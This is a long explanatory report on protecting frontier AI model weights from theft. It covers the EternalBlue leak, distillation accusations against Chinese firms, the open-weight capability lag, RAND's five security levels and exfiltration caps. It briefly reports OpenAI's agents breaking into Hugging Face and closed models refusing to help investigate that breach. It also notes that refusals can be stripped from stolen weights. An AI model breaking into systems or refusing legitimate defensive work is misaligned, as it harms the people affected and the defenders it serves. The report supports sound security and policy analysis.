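Some of the confusion arose because Anthropic had published a different result two days earlier, about lattice cryptography, a family of methods used in some of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic said that the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice those methods use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets the US standards, reviewed the work and remained confident in the standards (NIST (2026)). A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning was about another discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not say which companies had made that discovery, and its importance remains unclear.

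A thief might take either the method itself or the model's weights from a company that had made such a discovery. The method could be a few pages of mathematics or a short program, much easier to smuggle out than a terabyte of weights. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises this possibility and notes that AI companies have recently proved hackable. A thief with a working method could attack any encryption vulnerable to it until the owners replaced that encryption. Stolen weights would not immediately decrypt anything, but a state could use them, with its own mathematicians and chips, to search for further weaknesses. American companies told their government about their discoveries, whereas a hostile intelligence agency would have good reason to keep its own secret.

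New encryption cannot protect data that an adversary has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. A hospital that upgrades its systems in 2027 protects the records it sends from then on, but an intelligence agency that copied its traffic in 2025 still has the earlier records under the old encryption. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to upgrade the encryption keys of their most important systems and until 2035 to finish the whole transition. A frontier model could be stolen years before the transition is complete.

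The joint statement predicts that these abilities will spread anyway, including to cybercriminals and US adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Theft would spread them sooner, perhaps without the defenders' knowledge. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned of potentially catastrophic misuse if state-backed hackers obtained their models. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its summary in Daily Sabah.

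### The precedent of EternalBlue

The NSA itself lost control of EternalBlue, a program it had written to exploit a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the program and published it on 14 April 2017. On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypted the files it found and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. NotPetya, which used EternalBlue among other methods, followed on 27 June. It destroyed data on computers in Ukraine, then spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion and blamed the Russian military.

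Both attacks took place within eleven weeks of publication. The attackers could attach their own software to the NSA's, so they did not have to discover the flaw or write the hardest part of the code. Someone with stolen weights would likewise benefit from work that another organisation had paid for. The NSA could not recall its program, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA.

The comparison is less useful for predicting how quickly a leak would cause harm. EternalBlue was small enough to travel inside the malware and ran on ordinary computers. A frontier model is far too large for that and needs a data-centre server, so it could direct an attack but could not spread in the same way. Most people who downloaded its files could not use them immediately.

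In another respect, a leaked model could be worse than EternalBlue. EternalBlue relied on one flaw, which Microsoft had fixed on 14 March 2017, a month before the leak, and any computer with the update was safe from that method. No single update could protect against a model that can look for new flaws, though defenders could use similar models to find and fix many of them first. Even with EternalBlue, hundreds of thousands of computers still lacked the fix when WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft issued it. AISI's tests suggest that today's models can already attack poorly maintained systems of that kind.

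### How long would a stolen model remain useful?

A stolen copy keeps its abilities but loses its lead. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a frontier model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat this trend. If the doubling simply continued, newer models after a year could handle tasks

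2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

times as long as the stolen one could. Free models would be catching up as well. AISI found that the open-weight models it tested in 2026 performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On that evidence, a thief's advantage over people who merely waited for a free model might last only half a year. The gap could widen again, since the comparison was with models from before Mythos Preview, and AISI later found that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models.

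Half a year is long enough to do serious damage, and an ageing model stays dangerous to anyone who hasn't improved their defences. But large-scale use would require many chips. Suppose that one eight-chip server could process 5,000 tokens a second. An attack using 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's range tests, would occupy it for about five and a half hours, so the thief could make roughly four attempts a day. A thousand attempts a day would take about 230 servers with more than 1,800 chips, which cost tens of millions of dollars and are hard to hide from a supplier. The assumed speed could easily be several times too high or too low, but a small gang would still have to choose its targets. A state wouldn't face that limit, and could also use the model for its own AI research.

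Defenders have some months to keep ahead by using the newest closed models to find and fix flaws, provided the developer gives them access and the software's users install the fixes. The developer's safeguards can also obstruct defenders, a problem that a thief could avoid by removing the refusals from a stolen copy. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, leading Claude models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards misclassified the work as hacking, according to CBS News. The company used open-weight models instead.

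## Does guarding a model help if rivals can imitate it or release their own?

Guarding a model's weights costs money and gets in the way of the researchers who work with them. The case for it is much stronger when the model has a dangerous ability that its developer has kept from the public than when it has only ordinary abilities. Abilities also spread without theft, because rivals train their own models on a closed model's answers and some companies publish strong models for anyone to download. If the public will have something similar in a few months anyway, a leak would seem to do little more than bring the date forward.

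### What distillation copies and what it misses

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described the best-known version in 2015. In that version, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities and not just from its final answers. Suppose the teacher has to continue a sentence about a patient and gives "fever" a probability of 60%, "cough" 30% and "rash" 10%. If the student gives those words the probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, its penalty is

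−(0.6 × log *a* + 0.3 × log *b* + 0.1 × log *c*).

The penalty is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a single example teaches it about all three words.

A customer of a closed model normally sees only the words the model picked. Distillers therefore send it a large number of questions and train on the answers. The most useful answers include the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before reaching a conclusion, because a student model can learn the method from it as well as the result. Developers often hide or summarise this working, partly for that reason.

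Distillation is routine. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, as Helen Toner (2026) points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. But the leading American companies object when a competitor distils their models, which their terms of service forbid.

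Toner told the senators that nobody can steal a whole model through distillation. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but the developer still needs chips, engineers and a capable model to start from. It also copies only what appears in the original model's outputs. If filters block most requests for working cyberattacks, the developer can collect few examples to train on, whereas a thief with the weights could remove the model's refusals and directly use its ability to produce attacks.

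In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. The distilled data could not have replaced pre-training, but it would be an enormous fine-tuning set compared with the 52,000 examples used to fine-tune Stanford's Alpaca.

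### The accusations against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

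According to the advisory, the companies reached the models through grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies allege that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.

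The White House had already made the claim about Kimi K3 in July. Users had noticed that the model sometimes called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that it did so in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a developer could collect many conversations with Claude from the public web without querying it. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation, and some credited the model's technical innovations.

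The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory's accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory provided no evidence.

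DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the charge in 2025, during *Nature*'s peer review of its paper on the reasoning model R1. The company denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models but acknowledged that its web data could contain text written by other AI systems.

Beijing is right that American companies do this too. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. But that doesn't answer the more specific charge that the Chinese companies disguised their traffic to get around bans.

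The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek could have used the newer models for later versions of V3, so the mistake may be only in the dates, but it is a reason for caution about details that outsiders cannot check.

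There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale, because the American developers reported it from their own records, but only weak evidence that distillation accounts for most of the companies' progress. In April, Toner thought it unlikely that distillation was the primary factor, and she stressed that Chinese researchers are innovative. Even if Kimi K3 was trained on Fable 5's answers, as claimed, they probably entered only the last stages of training, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July.

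A developer can also fight distillation while it is happening, which is impossible once someone has the weights. It can ban accounts, and the agencies suggest quietly sending suspected distillers to a weaker model or altering the answers they get, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). But an honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without any explanation.

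A developer can most surely protect a model from distillation by not selling access to it. Anthropic tightly limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which left a distiller few accounts to hide among. Fable later brought some of Mythos's abilities to the general public, so anyone willing to open enough accounts could try to distill them.

Rivals can also learn from a developer without access to its model. Researchers who change jobs can take training methods with them, and a useful method may be short enough to explain in a sentence. Toner told the senators that in 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Guarding a model's weights would not prevent these leaks. But a rival who learns a method or obtains data must still train a model, which most criminals could not do.

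### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company that publishes its weights gives those criminals a finished model. Researchers usually measure how soon this happens by counting the months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, up from its October 2025 estimate of three.

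AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on its hacking tests. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate results for hacking and for visual reasoning, tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

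| Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, many tests combined | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 | CAISI |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | AISI |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 | AISI |
| Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 | AISI |
| Hacking, several tests combined | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
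| Furniture assembly from photographs | Open-weight models generally | About 7 | Epoch AI |

AISI's headline gap of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model even when it came out. The hacking gap has still narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured for the open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

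These numbers are less precise than they look. Epoch AI gives the open-weight Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Errors that affect every model in the same way would partly cancel out in a comparison, but a one-month difference between two estimates still means very little.

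A lag also measures only past progress. According to the calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 matched the score of a 3.4-month-old closed model on another combined index in June 2026. It scored 51, while the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. We can't infer from the 3.4-month lag how long an open-weight model would take to reach 60.

### Why the lag differs by ability

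Open-weight models do better on short tasks than on long attacks, where one failed step can end the attempt. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.2 solved none of the problems in a test of multi-stage attacks, although it often completed the early stages (*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). Irregular still judged the model's overall hacking ability to be close to that of closed models from a few months earlier, though less reliable.

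In a similar case, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder reports that it set a new record for open-weight models but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if the American models' safeguards had kept most working attacks out of the answers a distiller could collect. But no one has shown that this is the cause. Moonshot may have put less effort into the model's hacking skills, or had less computing power for the long rounds of training that they require.

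If the explanation is right, safeguards on a closed model both stop its users from causing harm and slow the spread of the same ability to open-weight models. Theft of the weights would bypass that delay completely.

### What a few months are worth to defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with early access to closed models can find flaws and get them fixed. A browser maker can do this in weeks, so a six-month lag is more than enough. The owner of an industrial control system may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and some medical devices never receive an update, so the lag is almost useless for protecting them. Six months is also short in biology, where protection might mean a new vaccine or better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

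Even the browser maker can lose part of its advantage. Firefox is open source, so outsiders can read a security fix in its code and learn of the flaw before users receive the update. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

Once an open-weight model reaches a given level of capability, it may also be cheap to use. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt on its simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these models, but an attacker could try it on many poorly defended targets.

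If the four-to-seven-month lag held for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, open-weight models would match their hacking ability between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of forecast. Its estimate of the lag came from comparisons with closed models up to February, and the two April models were a much larger jump than usual.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged that such models carry "real and distinct risks". According to CBS News, their main security argument was that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. Anthropic did not sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop,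 writing that the opposite was "at least as likely".

Both sides have money at stake, which is a reason to examine their arguments closely but not to dismiss them. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models and the cloud companies rent out servers for them, while Anthropic earns its revenue from closed models that compete with free ones.

The letter's supporters could soon point to a real case, Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after closed models refused to help, while the United States was considering a ban on open-weight models. The company could run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where no outside filter could wrongly flag the investigation as an attack.

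The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse them, but not that the weights have to be public. A closed developer could instead offer known security teams a version with fewer restrictions. But the developer would have to approve them in advance, and a small company or a hospital under attack may not have that approval.

Amodei's argument is stronger where a mistake would be severe, because a publisher cannot correct or withdraw an open-weight model after release. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping AISI and CAISI testers with attacks, and Moonshot cannot add new safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

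An American ban would work best against American publishers and hosting sites. It could not remove copies from foreign servers or force Chinese companies to stop publishing. Law-abiding American defenders would lose models that criminals could still obtain. A restriction adopted by every country able to train such models would avoid part of that problem, but copies already published would remain in use.

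### When a leak matters most

A leak does the most harm when a closed model can do something dangerous that no public model can. By June 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 on the simulated corporate network in AISI's tests. Stolen Opus 4.5 weights would then have given an attacker little extra help with that kind of work. In April, by contrast, no open-weight model could complete the whole attack as Mythos Preview had, so a leak that month would have given attackers an ability they could not get elsewhere.

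How much a thief gains also depends on when the theft happens. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it six months after that. A thief who copies the weights at the start gets their capabilities nine months before they are openly available, while one who copies them just before the open release gains almost nothing. A developer therefore needs its best security before release, when the public may not yet know that the model exists.

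A treaty that limited further development would make guarding a model more useful. The lag is only a few months because other companies are free to keep training and publishing models. If they all stopped, no public model would overtake a stolen one, and the thief could keep its advantage for years.

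## How well are the leading developers protected against theft?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep ordinary criminals from stealing their weights, but neither seems able to stop a determined attempt by a state such as China. People who know the two companies' security have said this, and Anthropic has admitted it about itself. Most discussions of the subject use a five-step scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

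### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND divides hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them. Its security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes, so a developer at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources, at most | Examples of measures it adds |
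|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, $1,000 | Two-step login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, physical login keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Approval by more than one person for sensitive access, a programme against insider threats, tests by elite outside hackers |
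| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, audits of all hardware, occasional integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, suppliers limited to the developer itself or extremely reliable firms |

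SL4 requires protection against much larger operations than SL3 does. If "several months" means four, an OC3 operation takes about 3.3 person-years of work (10 people × 4 months ÷ 12). An OC4 operation takes 100 person-years, about thirty times as much, yet RAND estimates that the top states can run more than 100 of these operations a year. An OC4 operation's $10 million budget is also small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop, so a government could fail several times and still spend much less on theft than on training.

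RAND is more cautious about SL5 than about the other levels. It says an SL4 system can "likely" stop most operations of the matching class, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

### The ways in

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine families. Four are ordinary hacking, in which an intruder exploits software flaws, uses stolen passwords, breaks the system that controls access, or goes around it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the model with weaker protection. A fifth covers methods specific to AI, such as attacks through the specialised software that runs models. The other four are eavesdropping and other ways of reaching isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, blackmail and planting a spy among job applicants.

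The experts estimated the chance that a single operation using each method would succeed against an average technology company. They gave even amateurs a 40% to 60% chance of tricking an employee, and criminal syndicates more than 80%. For bribery, they gave a lone professional hacker no more than a 20% chance and a criminal syndicate 60% to 80%. They thought an armed break-in was unlikely to work for anyone except a state that had made the theft a top priority. These figures are rounded judgements. An operation counted as a success if it brought the attackers closer to the weights, even if they might still have other defences to overcome.

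Strength against one family doesn't make up for weakness against another. A company could fix every flaw in its software and still lose its weights to an employee who took a bribe. RAND therefore asks for several independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose an attacker could defeat any one layer 30% of the time. The chance of defeating them all would be

- two layers: 0.3² = 9%
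- four layers: 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%
- eight layers: 0.3⁸ ≈ 0.007%.

In practice, security layers are rarely so independent. One administrator may be able to switch off several of them, which helps explain why the experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

The experts held similar views on SL1 and SL2 and differed mainly over details on SL3, but they agreed far less about the top of the scale. According to RAND, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

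### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined both companies' defences, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

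No official body certifies these ratings, and RAND says its lists of measures are not a complete standard. Two competent assessors could disagree about a company that has most of the SL3 measures but lacks a few. Whether the companies are at SL3 or just below it is therefore less important than that neither the assessments nor Rosen put either company near SL4.

Anthropic responded that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments, Gupta reports. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic had already written in the report's appendix on weight security that its protections were designed to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of undiscovered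 software flaws. Anthropic believed that no frontier developer was protected against those attackers.

Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and it differs from RAND's SL3 on insiders. SL3 covers attackers in RAND's OC3 class, which includes a senior researcher who steals, whereas Anthropic promises robust protection only against "basic" insider risk. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. This limit on Anthropic's promise matches the anonymous sources' rating and is better evidence than their word, because Anthropic had little to gain from admitting it.

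The August report lists ten protections, including limits on how much data can leave the network, two-person approval for access to weights, and central monitoring for unusual behaviour. Anthropic had already listed the first two when it introduced ASL-3. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but removed them from the public version, without showing which six they concern. Removing them is sensible because they might guide a thief, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell how well the protections work. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review but had not.

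*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company misses even its own target. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. But Claude runs in data centres that such companies own, where their staff can reach the machines. A cloud provider caught stealing from a customer would probably lose more than it gained, so such theft is unlikely. Anthropic would still be relying on the provider's interests as well as on its own defences.

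In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labeling suppliers exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, which let them use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic found out from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any model weights. Bloomberg's report that month about a group on Discord may describe the same episode.

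Less is public about OpenAI. In an older statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, the company said it offered its best models through an API to keep the weights and source code under its control. This does not protect them from someone who has broken into the network. The three researchers who reached OpenAI's private code in 2026 used commercially available AI models. They did not get the weights, which OpenAI may guard much better than its code, but RAND would class a team that small well below an intelligence service.

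Their success also suggests that the scale is ageing. RAND's estimates date from 2024, before any AI model could attack a whole simulated network by itself. If such a model lets one hacker do the work of ten, a company with every measure on the SL3 list may no longer be able to stop an OC3 attacker. Anthropic itself expects protection to become harder. According to ai.rud.is, it gave three reasons:

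- Developers keep adding data centres, and some of the providers have weaker security than others.
- AI improves attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defences.
- As developers make distillation and other misuse of their services more difficult, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

### What the other developers promise

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. In these documents, developers explain how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Most of the commitments were voluntary. The companies' promises about weight security are hard to compare because each company chose its own terms.

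Google DeepMind's 2025 framework made the most specific recommendations: roughly SL2 for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons or hacking, SL3 for one that greatly sped up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate such research. These are recommended levels, not a report of the security Google has achieved. Google also warned that one company's protections would benefit society much less if the rest of the field did not adopt them.

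OpenAI's April 2025 framework describes protections such as layered defences, restricted access and audits instead of specifying a RAND security level. In February 2025, Meta promised to limit access to its most dangerous models to a small group of experts, and to prevent theft where technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition would allow Meta to reject a measure as too expensive.

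xAI made the boldest claim. In August 2025 it stated that its security was already sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. That would put it at about SL3, level with or ahead of the reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the company offered little evidence that outsiders could check.

Chinese developers publish much less about weight security. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI release the weights of their main models, so they have less to protect once a model is out. They still have unreleased models, and Alibaba also sells closed ones. Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit that included investing in protecting unreleased weights, but this doesn't show which attackers the company can stop.

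### Why higher levels are slow and expensive

A company can buy or switch on many of the measures in SL1 and SL2, but SL4 and SL5 would change how its researchers work every day.

At SL5, a developer would isolate all weights that don't serve customers on a network with no outside connection, and even authorised staff could not carry large amounts of data out of the room. If the network developed a critical fault, engineers could not plug in an outside device to diagnose it. RAND accepts that the system might stay down for longer as a result.

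Weights that serve customers are harder to protect. A company earns money from a closed model by connecting it to the internet, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect a connected model from the most capable states. A developer could keep a particularly dangerous model on the isolated network, but would then lose most of the income from it.

Limits on staff access also slow research. People who fine-tune a model or study its behaviour need to work with it constantly, and they learn from one another's experiments. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer could not secure its weights unless it limited access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a strict limit unnecessary or impractical. RAND's compromise is software that lets researchers run experiments but not copy the weights, so fewer of them need direct access.

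Developers have little control over their supply chains. RAND already recommends at SL3 that a company monitor everything it buys, including air conditioners. At SL5, the hardware and software should come only from the developer or an extremely reliable source. But an AI company typically runs chips designed by Nvidia and made in Taiwan, often in a cloud provider's building. It can't replace all of these suppliers in a year or two, and it may not have enough influence to inspect their work.

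All this takes time that a competitor could use to get ahead. Rosen told the Financial Times that tighter security would slow the improvement of models and have a real economic cost, according to 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese account of the report. Even partial improvements can delay development. Anthropic postponed a training stage by more than a month to protect its weights.

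### How long would SL5 take?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It suggested that the most advanced protections might take about five years to develop and install, though it gave this figure as an example rather than a forecast based on a detailed plan. On that timeline, protections would be ready around 2029 if serious work had started in 2024, but RAND doubted that it would start unless someone pressed for it.

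The obstacle seems to be engineering and money more than science. RAND deliberately left out measures that needed new research or might turn out to be impossible. Much of the equipment still has to be designed, especially a tamper-resistant device that would run a model without releasing its weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. On their list, ranked by importance, that device came eighth, and a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first.

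Since 2025 the SL5 Task Force has been drafting designs and standards for SL5 facilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had launched "moonshot" research projects, including a search for unconventional ways to achieve much stronger information security. Neither effort has produced a working SL5 facility.

Open-weight models now catch up within months, so today's models will be obsolete before such a facility exists. SL5 would therefore protect the models of about 2030. Developers still have reason to start early, because the theft of those models may be far more dangerous and most of these protections take a long time to add after training.

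### Who should pay and act?

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, puts most of the responsibility on the companies. She told the Financial Times that they could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, wrote letters about the companies' security on 30 September 2026, two months before the ratings became public.

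Rosen, who directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told the newspaper that the companies need classified threat assessments and specialised security expertise from the government. Anthropic's call for continued cooperation is close to her position. It also suits Anthropic's interests, because with government help the company would not have to solve the problem or pay for it alone.

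Governments have a sound economic reason to fund security, because a theft would harm many people besides the developer. As an invented example, suppose a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and a $1 billion security programme would reduce the probability of theft by ten percentage points. On average, the programme would save the developer $0.5 billion (0.1 × 5), half its cost, and society as a whole $5.5 billion (0.1 × 55). A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore refuse to pay for the programme, even though the benefit to society would be 5.5 times the cost.

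Gekker and colleagues likewise recommend public investment in protections that a company cannot justify commercially. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and governments and could profit if others followed their advice. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. The argument about who bears the losses would hold regardless of their financial interest.

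A lack of classified intelligence does not excuse a company for falling short of SL3. In 2024 RAND listed eight urgent measures, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access and hiring skilled outsiders to attempt a theft. RAND thought a company could complete most of them within about a year if it made them a priority. More than two years later, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can fairly blame missing intelligence for failing to finish that work. Their case for government help is much stronger at SL4 and SL5, where the attackers are foreign states.

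A legal requirement would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, since rivals would have to accept the same delays. Anthropic's earlier statement, *Frontier Model Security*, proposed that the US government make two-person approval and secure software development conditions of its contracts. The government could introduce these conditions before passing any new law. They would apply to cloud providers as well as AI companies, but not to foreign developers that sell nothing to the US government.

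## What keeps a model from being copied out, and does anything work afterwards?

Developers can make a model slower and riskier to copy, but they have little power over a copy that a capable thief already holds. Several protections against copying are in use today, and stronger ones have been prototyped or proposed. Of the safeguards that stay inside a stolen model, only removing dangerous material from its training data has done fairly well in tests, and so far mainly for biology.

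### Access limits and approval by two people

A thief first needs permission to read the weights, or the account of someone who has it. Developers therefore keep the list of authorised people short and require a second person to approve any request to open or move the weights, so that one bribed engineer or stolen password is not enough. If one authorised person in 500 would help a thief, and the system picks the approver at random, the chance that both people on a request would help is 1 in 250,000 (500 × 500). But if a dishonest engineer can choose the approver, or colleagues routinely approve each other's requests without reading them, the second approval adds much less protection.

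Anthropic says that two-person approval is one of more than 100 controls behind its ASL-3 standard. Another allows employees' computers to run only approved programs, which blocks a thief's software. Nobody has published a measurement of how many thefts such controls prevent.

The main weakness of requiring approval to access the weights is that the server that handles customer requests has to load them without approval. An intruder who takes over that server may therefore not need approval either.

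### Caps on outgoing data

An intruder who reaches a model's weights still has to get them out of the data center. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed limiting how much data can leave, which would make the weights slow to steal because they are so large. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a later post on the same idea, gives the example of a server whose only cable to the outside carries at most 100 gigabytes a day, even if an intruder has complete control of the server. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of such a limit in 2025.

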